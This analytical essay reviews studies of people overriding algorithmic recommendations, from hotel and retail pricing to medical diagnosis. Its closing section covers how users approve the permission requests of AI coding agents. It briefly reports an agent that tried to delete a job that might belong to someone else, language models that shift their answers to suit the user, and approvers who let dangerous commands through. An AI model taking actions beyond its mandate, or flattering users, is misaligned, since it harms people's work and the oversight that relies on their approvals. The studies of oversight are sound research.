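Garcia and colleagues had no access to the algorithm, so they inferred the exaggeration from the way managers discounted its recommendations. They also consider several other explanations, including that the company cared more about revenue than profit. Such a company would recommend prices that were too low, but managers discounted increases and decreases about equally.

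The system usually did not adopt managers' prices. After a manager set a price that differed from the recommendation, the system immediately changed its recommendation in 83% of cases, but only 13% of these changes matched the manager's price. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that managers knew better and the system learned from them, because the system should then have adopted their prices.

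A simpler explanation, which the study omits, is that managers gave the advice too little weight, as people do in many experiments. A manager who puts a weight of 0.725 on the recommendation and the rest on the current price would produce the same average pass-through even if the recommendations weren't exaggerated. The study's data can't easily be used to distinguish this from a sensible response to exaggeration. However, the case for delegation depends much more on how rarely managers changed prices than on why they only partly followed the recommendations when they did.

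### What delegation would save

In the model, a company that could publish prices itself would have no reason to exaggerate. The price would then reflect x exactly and ignore y and z. As a share of the loss from never changing prices, the remaining loss would be

loss = (σy² + σz²) / (σx² + σy² + σz²)

where σx², σy² and σz² are the variances of the three parts of the best price change. The top of the fraction is the variance of what only the manager can know, and the bottom is the total variance.

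At Hotel A, the estimated standard deviations are 3.2% for x, 9.2% for y and 12.6% for z. Their squares are 10.24, 84.64 and 158.76, so the loss under delegation is 243.40/253.64, or 0.960. The same calculation for Hotel G, where the standard deviations are 3.2%, 2.6% and 3.5%, gives 19.01/29.25, or 0.650. Garcia and colleagues report 0.961 and 0.643, and rounding in the standard deviations can account for the differences.

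Delegation would therefore cut the loss by about 4% at Hotel A and 36% at Hotel G. The algorithm's information has the same standard deviation, 3.2%, at both hotels. If equal pricing errors cost both hotels the same, delegation would save them the same amount of money. The percentages differ because the algorithm lacks information on far more of what moves the best price at Hotel A than at Hotel G.

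The table gives the results for all nine hotels. The last three columns show how much each arrangement reduces the loss from wrong prices compared with never changing prices.

| Hotel | Estimated exaggeration factor | Present practice | Present practice, after the cost of managers' time | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.16 | 0.9% | 0.2% | 3.9% |
| B | 1.19 | 2.3% | 1.0% | 12.5% |
| C | 1.20 | 3.3% | 1.6% | 27.3% |
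| D | 1.45 | 3.0% | 1.6% | 16.5% |
| E | 1.35 | 3.0% | 1.4% | 23.9% |
| F | 1.52 | 1.0% | 0.4% | 22.6% |
| G | 1.40 | 3.2% | 1.6% | 35.7% |
| H | 1.67 | 0.9% | 0.2% | 9.1% |
| I | 1.08 | 1.7% | 0.6% | 8.0% |

By this measure, the hotels were doing little better than if they had never changed a price. About 80% of the gain from delegation comes from changing prices more often. Removing the exaggeration from the recommendations contributes another 10%, and so does saving the manager's time. If the recommendations stayed exaggerated after delegation, the reduction at Hotel G would still be about 33%, instead of 36%.

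Copying an exaggerated price therefore does much less harm than leaving an old price in place. In the earlier example, copying €144 when the algorithm's data justified €140 added €8 to the loss, while keeping €120 would have added €200. The recommendations also helped overall. Without them, managers would have reduced the loss by at most 0.4%, because they would rarely have found it worthwhile to set a price by hand.

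These are percentages of the loss from wrong prices, which may be a small share of revenue. At a price of €120, the 3.2% standard deviation of the algorithm's information is about €3.84. On the demand curve used earlier, acting on that information would save about €7 a night out of revenue of €7,200. That curve is invented, but it shows that a hotel could cut its pricing loss by a third and see almost no change in its accounts.

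### Valuable knowledge that managers rarely used

Managers' knowledge accounts for about 2.2 times as much of the variation in the best price as the algorithm's, based on the pooled estimates in the paper's table. Those estimates imply that the algorithm's share of the information is about 31%, because 0.038² is 31% of 0.038² + 0.053² + 0.019². The paper's text gives that share as under 20%, but the table is the better guide. In a July 2022 draft, Garcia and colleagues gave under 20% as the managers' share instead, so the sentence in the text seems to have caused some confusion.

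Using that knowledge takes time. In the pooled estimates, the median cost of looking at a price is about 20 times the average loss from leaving it unchanged. The extra work of setting a price by hand typically costs about ten times as much as looking. A manager with these costs is right to ignore most recommendations, even though the hotel loses revenue as a result.

Such high costs are hard to take literally. In the model, anything that stops a manager from changing a price counts as a cost, which could include a day off or a wish to keep prices stable. Garcia and colleagues argue that fear of annoying guests can't be the main cost, because setting a price by hand seems to cost far more than copying one, and guests don't know which the manager did. This is a good argument, but it doesn't rule out other reasons for leaving prices alone. If some managers could tell at a glance that the current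 price was fine, part of what looks like inertia would be good judgement, and delegation would lose that judgement.

### No hotel actually delegated its prices

*On the strategic interaction of AI advisors and human managers*, the University of Salzburg's summary of the study, reports that delegation "would increase hotel revenues". That claim is stronger than the evidence supports, because no hotel in the study handed its prices over to the algorithm. Garcia and colleagues fitted their model to seven statistics about prices and recommendations, such as how often managers changed a price and how often they copied a recommendation, but none about bookings. A close fit therefore doesn't show that the recommended prices would have earned more than the hotels' actual prices.

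The model assumes that the algorithm's information is sound. It treats x as a genuine part of the best price change, so the formula can never show honest delegation doing worse than leaving prices unchanged. If some recommendations are based on faulty data, a hotel that delegates will publish those too, and the formula leaves out the harm.

The model also probably overstates what managers know. When they set prices by hand, it treats the variation that the recommendations can't explain as useful knowledge, but some of it is probably noise, like the random error in overrides discussed earlier. If so, managers know less than the estimates imply, and the algorithm's share of the real information is larger. The two assumptions bias the estimated gain in opposite directions, and it is hard to tell which matters more without comparing the results of different prices.

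The estimate of the managers' knowledge is also hard to reconcile with the earlier paper, in which Garcia and colleagues used managers' delays to estimate how guests respond to prices. That method works if the system already has whatever managers know about demand. The researchers thought this plausible because the company trains managers to report local news. But in the later study, managers hold about 69% of the information that determines the best price. Both could be true if managers mostly know about things other than demand, like the absent chef. However, it would be surprising if such things mattered more than twice as much as everything the algorithm knows from bookings, weather, local events and competitors' prices.

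Estimates for individual hotels also depend on how the researchers fit the model. The main version requires the exaggeration to be the company's best choice. When Garcia and colleagues dropped this requirement, the gain from delegation fell from 16.5% to 6.6% at Hotel D and rose from 8.0% to 18.3% at Hotel I. The estimated gain at Hotel A was 12.6% in their August 2022 slides and 3.9% in the accepted paper. Delegation beat present practice at every hotel in all three sets of estimates, so that result is more reliable than the size of the gain. But all three sets rest on the same assumptions about the information available to the algorithm and the manager.

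### When the manager should keep control

In the model, delegation can do worse than present practice if managers know enough and can often change prices with little effort. When Garcia and colleagues roughly doubled the spread of the effort required, on a logarithmic scale, almost effortless changes became more common. Present practice then did better than delegation if managers held a large enough share of the information.

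A manager who sets a random one in 20 prices perfectly and leaves the rest unchanged removes 5% of the loss. Before counting the manager's time, that is better than delegation at Hotel A, but at Hotel G the manager would have to set more than a third of prices perfectly to match delegation.

The nine hotels are a favourable case for delegating prices to the algorithm because their managers also have a family business to run. A full-time revenue manager at a large hotel may be able to review far more prices, and to learn of a coach party or a festival before the algorithm can account for it, so the estimates provide little evidence about such hotels.

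Better algorithms would help under either arrangement. In a simulation that gave the algorithm a larger share of the information, results under current practice improved because managers copied better recommendations. But the managers' costs kept them from realising much of the gain, and delegation still did better unless the algorithm had almost no information. The exaggeration grew as the algorithm's share increased. It then levelled off because managers were copying so often that misleading them became expensive.

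The study compares the present arrangement only with full delegation, under which everything the manager knows is ignored. A hotel could instead let the algorithm's price take effect unless the manager changed it, or delegate only price changes within a set range, as some pricing companies allow. With the first of these alternatives, if a busy manager did nothing, the hotel would charge the algorithm's latest price instead of one from last month, and the manager could still step in when a group cancelled.

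If delegating would benefit both the hotels and the company, it is puzzling that hotels don't already do it. Garcia and colleagues suggest that managers may see the system as biased or expect it to make costly mistakes. The company may also prefer to give recommendations, because the hotel then remains responsible for the final price and can't easily tell whether bad results came from poor advice or poor management.

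They expect a similar conflict wherever acting takes more effort than doing nothing, such as when a shop manager can decline to restock or a parole board can keep a prisoner in custody. The shop is more like the hotel, because a company that sells restocking software has an obvious interest in frequent, accurate orders. The designers of a parole tool would have this reason to exaggerate only if they wanted the board to act on their advice more often than it does.

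## What overrides did in retail, forecasting, hiring and child protection

Garcia and colleagues had to estimate the effect of delegation from a model because none of the nine hotels had tried it. Some retailers have tested it experimentally by letting people override an algorithm as usual, applying the overrides to only some stores or products, and comparing the results.

### Retailers that ignored some overrides

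Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, studied an American chain that sells replacement car parts. An algorithm used local car registrations, the weather and each part's sales history to flag underperforming parts for removal from particular stores. The chain's buyers, called merchants, could override it by keeping a part on the shelf. They did so more than half the time, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021).

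For 12 months, a retail chain followed human overrides of algorithmic recommendations for more than 30,000 parts in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random. Stores that followed the overrides were 5.77% less profitable. But the overrides raised profitability by more than 23% on parts new to the market, while reducing it on mature and declining ones.

Merchants could get good information about new parts from the original manufacturers, whom they often talk to. While a car is under warranty, a dealer repairs it with parts bought from the original manufacturer, so manufacturers learn which parts are selling before the chain has much sales history. For older parts, the algorithm has years of sales data and merchants have less to add.

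There were too few new parts to make up for the losses on the rest. Suppose new parts earned 5% of the chain's profit. A 23% gain on them would add 1.15% to total profit, so the overrides of older parts must have reduced it by 6.92% to produce the overall loss of 5.77%. Following the overrides only for new parts would then have raised profit by 1.15%. The chain could apply this rule in advance, because it knows how long each part has been on the market.

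A later experiment had the opposite result overall. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) studied a spare-parts chain where merchants could change the forecast that went into an inventory algorithm. The merchants' overrides raised profitability by 4.92% compared with automation alone.

This partly supports practitioners' preference for input overrides. But the two trials involved different algorithms and decisions, and neither compared input and output overrides directly, so the type of override may not explain the difference.

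In the *Web Appendix* to the paper, Kesavan and colleagues derive a version of the one-half condition and check it against their data. The merchants' changes had a variance of 2,361, and their covariance with the error they needed to correct was 2,065. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives a b of about 0.87, well above one half. The changes reduced the variance of the forecast error by 1,768. Applying only 87% of each change would have reduced it by 1,806, only slightly more. The merchants' changes were therefore close to the right size overall, although b mainly reflects the largest changes.

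Most of the benefit came from a small share of the parts. For new parts, the merchants cut the average squared forecast error from 5.98 to 2.35, after adjusting for the number of stores. For established parts, the error stayed at about 2.25. The top-earning 10% of parts from the previous year accounted for about two thirds of the profit gain. The gain from the top 30% exceeded the overall gain because overrides reduced profit on some lower-earning parts.

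Merchants overrode the forecasts at similar rates for higher-earning and lower-earning established parts (82% and 79%), but only the higher earners became significantly more profitable as a result.

The profit gain was also larger for parts from large suppliers than for parts from small ones, while the accuracy gain was about the same for both. A company that judged its merchants only by forecast accuracy would miss this difference.

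### Discounts at Zalando

At Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, an algorithm sets the price unless a manager intervenes. The hotel study did not test this arrangement, but *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on it. Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando.

Each week, the algorithm chooses a discount from 0% to 70% for each product in each country, aiming for the highest profit that still meets a revenue target. Category managers, who specialise in goods such as men's outdoor sportswear, can lower the price further but can't raise it. Their interventions accounted for about 7% of daily prices, 15% of revenue and 7% of profit.

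The smaller experiment covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries. To limit the risk to the business, the researchers included only the worse half of the managers' interventions. They ranked the interventions by comparing the profit margins that the company's software predicted at the manager's price and at the algorithm's price. For 15 days, they blocked the interventions for randomly chosen groups of similar products, without telling the managers.

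Blocking these interventions raised prices by roughly a third, cut revenue by 60% and increased profit by 237%. The profit increase is less dramatic than the percentage suggests because the starting profit was small. At the managers' prices, half of these products made a profit and the other half made a loss that partly offset it.

The larger experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days, and blocked both good and bad interventions. The table shows how blocking affected products on which managers had intervened.

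| Interventions blocked | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| All | −38% | −13% (not statistically significant) |
| The half with the worse predictions | −21% | +10% (not statistically significant) |
| The half with the better predictions | −51% | −32% |

Blocking the better half of the interventions cut profit by about a third, so managers were helping when they made them. The evidence that the worse half hurt profit is weaker than the smaller experiment suggested, because when the larger experiment also blocked this kind of intervention, the plausible effect on profit ranged from a 9% loss to a 30% gain. Across all products, including those that managers left alone, revenue and profit each fell by about 4%, but neither change was statistically significant.

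Huelden and colleagues suggest that Zalando should block the interventions its software predicts will do badly and keep the rest. They say the software can predict that a manager's price will beat the algorithm's because the algorithm has safety limits, such as a maximum price change from one week to the next, that managers can exceed. These limits guard against bad forecasts. But if the forecast supports a deeper discount than the limits allow, and a manager who follows fashion closely proposes one, both the forecast and the manager's judgement are reasons to think the discount is right.

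Zalando might have achieved some of the same gain by loosening the limits without managers' help. The experiments didn't test this, so they can't show how much of the gain came from the managers' knowledge.

Managers' discounts apply in every country, so a manager who takes 40% off a ski jacket to clear it in Spain also takes 40% off in Norway, where it might have sold at full price. This may explain some of the harm, since discounts varied more between countries when the researchers blocked interventions.

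The short trials may also make blocking look better than it is. A coat that doesn't sell at a high price in November may need a deeper discount in January, after the experiment has ended. And because Zalando has a revenue target, a discount that slightly lowers profit but greatly raises revenue isn't necessarily a mistake.

### Pharmacy managers who raised prices

*Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* (Iris Wang et al., 2024) describes what happened when a large Chinese pharmacy chain let store managers change the prices of some products. Managers started doing so after two months, and tended to raise the prices of expensive drugs. Sales and revenue fell significantly.

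The managers received a share of their store's revenue, so they lost money too. Wang says in Gies College of Business' *Discretionary pricing can lead to reduced revenue* (2024) that a manager can immediately see how much more each sale will bring in, but can't easily see how many sales the higher price will lose. Laboratory participants made the same mistake. They raised prices further when they had to click to see information about demand, and did better after repeated decisions with immediate feedback.

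Less-experienced managers caused most of the lost revenue. Experienced managers caused no significant loss, which suggests that they avoided the mistake but doesn't show that their local knowledge helped. Losses were also larger in stores with little competition, which is surprising if customers were leaving for other pharmacies, though managers with few competitors may have felt free to raise prices further.

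Lower revenue doesn't always mean lower profit. Suppose a drug costs the chain €60, and 100 customers buy it at €100. Revenue is €10,000 and profit is €4,000. If the manager charges €110 and 88 customers buy it, revenue falls to €9,680 but profit rises to €4,400. The managers did worse on the measure that determined their pay, but the chain may have lost less than the revenue figures suggest. The trial is also only indirect evidence about algorithms, because the prices that managers replaced may not have been set by one.

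### Managers who wanted to clear the shelves

Experiments like these measure what overrides do, but observational studies can show more about why people make them. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) examines clearance sales at the Spanish fashion chain Zara. Each week, software recommended a new price for each category of clothes, and one manager for each country made the decision.

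In a 2008 pilot in two countries, Zara's software increased clearance revenue by 5.8%. Managers' bonuses depended on revenue, so Zara expected them to follow the software's recommendations. In the winter sale of 2010, managers followed 61% of recommendations in countries where Zara owned the stores, and 46% in countries where a franchise owned them.

These rates aren't comparable with those at the hotels. At least half of the software's recommendations were to leave the price alone, so a manager who did nothing would have followed at least half of them, while a hotel manager who did nothing would have ignored nearly all of the recommendations they received.

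Zara's managers usually chose a lower price when they overrode a recommendation. Before the software arrived, they had marked clothes down if, at the current rate of sales, some stock would be left at the end of the sale. That rule helps sell the remaining stock but can reduce revenue. For example, if a store can sell 70 of its last 100 shirts at €20 or all 100 at €12, the higher price brings in €1,400 and the lower price only €1,200.

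Managers seem to have kept following the old rule. In countries with Zara's own stores, each extra week the stock would last made a manager 0.9 percentage points more likely to depart from the recommendation and increased the average size of the departure by about 11%. Franchise managers showed a similar pattern. The weekly report prominently displayed stock and the speed of sales, and Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca argue that this drew managers' attention away from revenue.

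A heavier workload affected the two groups differently. For each extra price within a product group, managers of Zara's own stores became 2.6 percentage points more likely to depart from the recommendation, while franchise managers became 1.5 points less likely, though the franchise result is less certain. Busy managers at headquarters may have fallen back on the old routine, which included merging price categories to reduce the number of decisions. Franchise managers may have been more willing to follow the software because they didn't sit among colleagues who could compare their results.

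To increase adherence, Zara added a measure of revenue to managers' screens in 2011, but this had no significant effect. In 2012 it added each manager's figure for the same week of the previous year, which made the measure easier to interpret. Adherence in franchise countries then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to countries with Zara's own stores.

Zara changed the screen for everyone at once, so this wasn't a randomised experiment. Franchise managers had started with lower adherence and might have caught up anyway. Adherence rose by 15 points among the quarter of franchise managers who had previously followed the fewest recommendations, and fell by 5 points among those who had followed the most. Some of this would have happened without the new screen, because unusually high and low figures tend to move back towards the average.

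The study has little information on how much each departure cost. Revenue rose along with adherence between 2010 and 2013, but other things changed too. The pilot is still the main reason to think managers should have followed the software more often.

People can also override a recommendation to please somebody else. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes a study by Choi, Forker, Grabner and Sedatole of managers at a car-parts retailer, who chose the parts each store stocked. Some stores belonged to independent owners, who were careful with cash and tended to see the software as a sales ploy. Managers overrode recommendations about equally often for independent and company-owned stores, but 37% of their overrides for independent stores reduced the stock, compared with 7% for company-owned stores. These reductions often kept out parts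 that would probably have sold.

The managers overrode 48% of recommendations in the product category studied. The researchers judged 38% of all decisions to be mistaken overrides and another 10% to be failures to override a recommendation the manager could possibly have improved. Together, these make 480 errors per 1,000 decisions. The managers also made 480 overrides per 1,000 decisions, of which only about 100 were right. If the other 380 replaced sound recommendations, accepting every recommendation would have led to about 200 errors, so these managers resemble Manager B in the earlier example.

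Managers' overrides did better when the software had less useful data. Managers were somewhat more likely to override recommendations for new parts and parts with volatile demand, and their judgement improved stocking decisions in those cases. This agrees with Kesavan and Kushwaha's result for new parts, but it is weaker evidence because the overrides were not randomly assigned.

### Adjusted forecasts and hiring tests

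*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies. Adjustments improved accuracy on average at three of the four.

Large adjustments tended to help more than small ones. Upward adjustments were much less likely to improve accuracy than downward ones, and more often went in the wrong direction. A forecaster may cut a forecast after hearing that a customer is leaving, but may raise one just because they hope a promotion will work. Fildes and colleagues interpret the pattern as a bias towards optimism.

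A company could ask for better evidence before anyone raises a forecast, and discourage small changes. *Against Your Better Judgment?*, which combines a survey of 149 forecasters with four case studies, concludes that many organisations would forecast more accurately if they limited adjustments.

Hiring is harder to study because a firm never sees how the applicants it rejected would have done. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) examined 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, from most to least promising, and managers could still hire a yellow applicant when a green one was available. After the firms introduced the test, new employees stayed in their jobs about 15% longer.

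Hoffman and colleagues then compared managers who made many such exceptions with managers who made few. Among managers who faced similar applicants, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. If exceptions mainly reflected what managers had learned in interviews, those managers should have hired better employees.

This suggests that managers overrode the test too often, though some of their exceptions may have been good. The researchers did not assign exceptions at random, so managers who made many of them may also have run less pleasant workplaces. Length of employment is also an incomplete measure, because a firm might prefer a very productive employee who leaves early. Hoffman and colleagues checked the available productivity data and found no sign that managers were trading longer employment for higher productivity.

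### Call workers who resisted wrong scores

The evidence from child protection is more favourable to human judgement. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Software helps them by using government records to calculate a risk score for each report.

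A technical fault caused the software to miscalculate some of the scores. The researchers later worked out the correct scores, so they could see how workers had responded to the wrong ones. The software influenced the workers' decisions, but they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

Child protection call workers heard the allegation from the caller and could look up the family's records, so a low score from the algorithm could conflict with what they already knew. Students in a flight simulator could also have checked their instruments, but the call workers had more experience and much stronger reasons to care about the result.

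They only partly resisted the wrong scores, and some still affected decisions. "Wrong" here also means different from the score the software should have displayed. A correctly calculated score can still be a poor guide to whether a child is in danger, and the study doesn't show whether the overrides made children safer. It does show that people can catch some faults that full automation would have let through, a benefit that the estimates for the nine hotels left out.

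### People and AI compared with either alone

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured how well people and AI did separately and together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

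Combining people with AI produced better results than either alone where people were better than the AI, but worse results than the AI alone where the AI was better. This makes sense if people who are good at a task are also good at telling when advice about it is wrong. Combinations also tended to do worse at making decisions than at creating content such as text or images.

These results cover AI systems from 2023 and earlier. Amin and colleagues' model suggests that combinations of people and AI may fall short more often as AI improves. But the merchants who adjusted forecasts raised profits above those from automation alone.

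The table compares the field studies on the conditions for a helpful override.

| Decision | Did people know something useful that the algorithm didn't? | Were the changes the right size? | Did people share the organisation's goal? | Result of overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing car parts from shelves | Yes for new parts, apparently little for older ones | Does not apply | Apparently | Profitability 5.77% lower overall, but higher on new parts |
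| Forecasting demand for spare parts | Yes, mainly for new parts and high earners | Nearly (b was about 0.87) | Apparently | Profitability 4.92% higher |
| Discounts at Zalando | Probably in some cases | Often not, because discounts were the same in every country | Mostly | Better half raised profit; worse half clearly lowered it in only one of two experiments |
| Pharmacy prices | Little sign of it | No, prices rose too far to maximise revenue | Yes, through their pay | Revenue fell, mainly under less-experienced managers |
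| Clearance prices at Zara | Not tested | Price cuts probably too large | Partly, but they also wanted to clear stock | Not measured directly |
| Stocking car parts | Yes for new parts and volatile demand | Not reported | Less so when serving independent stores | Mostly mistaken, but helpful where data were limited |
| Supply-chain forecasts | Probably, when changes were large | Small changes often did harm | Unclear, given the optimism | Accuracy improved at three of four companies |
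| Hiring | Not enough to justify most exceptions | Does not apply | Unclear | Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner |
| Screening child-welfare reports | Yes, from calls and family records | Does not apply | Presumably | Workers resisted some wrong scores; effect on children unknown |

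## Advice from language models and approval of AI agents' actions

The algorithms in the field studies mostly produced a price, a score or a forecast. A language model, software such as ChatGPT that generates text, can also give reasons for its recommendation. Suppose a hotel manager asks one what to charge for Friday, and it recommends €140 because a trade fair will fill the town. A manager who knows the fair has been cancelled can reject the price at once. But a persuasive explanation can make a bad price look well researched. The model may express more confidence than its accuracy justifies, or change its answer to suit the manager.

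### Do explanations help people spot mistakes?

Research conflicts on how explanations affect people's use of AI advice, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested explanations of advice from a multi-modal AI, which combines different kinds of data. Explanations increased the share of correct advice that participants followed, from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode 37.7% of wrong advice when it came with explanations and 40.0% when it did not, a difference that could easily be chance. People followed the advice slightly more with explanations, but there was no sign that they got better at telling good advice from bad.

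That can still improve results if most of the advice is good. If 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, these figures imply that people would accept about 42 more right ones and only about two more wrong ones. However, anything else that made people more compliant would have the same effect.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no gain in accuracy from the explanations. Participants who saw only the AI's predictions relied more on right predictions than on wrong ones. Explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions as much as on right ones, and sometimes more. Persuasive explanations made people take longer to decide, so saving effort probably doesn't explain the extra reliance.

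The results were much better in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Recovered when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and predicted probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
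| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

These figures imply that the AI answered 60% of the questions correctly. Participants who saw only its answers would have done better by accepting all of them, while those who also saw the language model's explanations did better than the AI. Explanations may work unusually well for LSAT questions because readers can check the reasoning against the text of the question. In contrast, a manager who reads that a trade fair will fill the town needs other information to check that prediction.

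The format of an explanation also affects how much it helps. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with no help or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. The output was a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help. The other two formats made no significant difference.

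When the model's first choice was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis 63–80% of the time with the ranked list, compared with 25–31% with the bare answer and 30% with the reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that seeing five diagnoses makes people less likely to think of others. But the model gave only four to seven wrong answers in each format, and not always on the same cases, so some of the difference may come from the cases.

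They also conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians catch the model's errors. Radiologists rejected wrong answers more often with reasoning than with the ranked list, but about as often with reasoning as with the bare answer. Part of the reasoning's 7.2-point advantage in accuracy over the bare answer may reflect better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 16 cases with reasoning and 15 without. A regression that allowed for this still favoured the reasoning, but the advantage was not significant in the cases where every format was right or every format was wrong.

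### Physicians given flawed advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

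The physicians with flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. If the three flawed recommendations caused the whole gap in reasoning scores, the average gap in those cases was about 23 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on physicians who read the advice was probably larger.

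The trial had no group without advice, so it can't show how much harm the errors did. If unaided physicians would have scored 73%, the advice containing errors did no harm overall, and the other group benefited from better advice. The result does show that 20 hours of training did not make physicians immune to wrong recommendations.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent prose makes automation bias worse but found no study that tested this directly. It describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which a wrong category was evidently enough to mislead many experts. The 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a category they believed an AI had suggested. When the category was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

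Physicians also make too little use of good advice from language models. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone. In the radiology experiment, GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, found no detectable difference between physicians' notes from consultations with and without the chatbot. This result is evidence that physicians did not copy the chatbot wholesale, but it doesn't show what they did when the chatbot was wrong.

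### Confidence and agreement

In the LSAT experiment, showing the AI's predicted probabilities helped participants recover from its wrong answers but made them less willing to follow its right ones, so accuracy barely changed. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research finding that people can rely less on a language model's answer when the model expresses uncertainty in the first person, for example with "I'm not sure". This helps only if the model expresses more uncertainty when it is more likely to be wrong. Otherwise, people discount right answers along with wrong ones. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites evidence that people are more sensitive to whether a model's responses are consistent than to whether they are correct. People may therefore also miss errors that a model repeats.

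A more informative signal of reliability seems to help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested 72 physicians with AI training, who diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers again planted errors in the advice for three cases. Some physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, as well as a score and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three different language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

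The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. Other language models may also detect planted errors more easily than natural ones, because different models can make the same mistakes. The traffic light might therefore work less well in a hospital.

Evidence on language models' agreement with users is more limited. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) uses simulated consultations to measure how much a patient's preferred diagnosis changes the model's. It doesn't measure whether real patients accept more wrong answers as a result.

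When a language model tends to adopt the user's answer, their agreement can become weaker evidence that the answer is right. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the user's first answer is right 60% of the time, and a model that answers independently is right 80% of the time. When they agree, the answer is right 86% of the time. If the model instead switches to the user's answer in half the cases where it would have disagreed, an answer they agree on is right only 69% of the time. The model also gives the right answer in only 40% of the cases where the user is wrong, down from 80%.

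A user who doesn't know about the switching will be too confident, because the model's agreement partly repeats the user's own opinion. A hotel manager can reduce this risk by asking the model for a price before mentioning €120.

### Approving an agent's actions

An *AI agent* is software that carries out a task in many steps, for example by running commands and changing files. The person supervising it may have to approve a stream of requests without knowing what each one will do. Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, gives an example adapted from its incident log in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A user asked an agent to cancel a computing job, and the agent chose the job with the closest matching name and tried to delete it. The command might have looked fine to someone asked to approve it. They would have had to look up the job to find out that it could belong to somebody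 else.

In the same post, Anthropic says that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, accept 93% of permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, gives a figure of 97%. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some point turned off the requests or told the software to stop asking about a type of command, and that 25% of interactive sessions began with the requests turned off.

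Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced users gave an AI agent more freedom but also interrupted it more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users, where a turn is one uninterrupted stretch of the agent's work.

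Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each action (in the loop) to watching and stepping in when necessary (on the loop). This is plausible, but an agent that doesn't have to wait for approval can do more in each turn, which gives the user more to interrupt. Users also interrupted for many reasons. In a sample that Claude classified, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start than those who gave up.

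### What a 97% approval rate means

Users might approve 97% of an agent's requests because the agent is reliable, or because they have stopped checking. As with managers C and D in the earlier example, it is impossible to tell which from the approval rate alone, because the rate doesn't show whether the 3% that users rejected were the harmful requests.

In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session but fell to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

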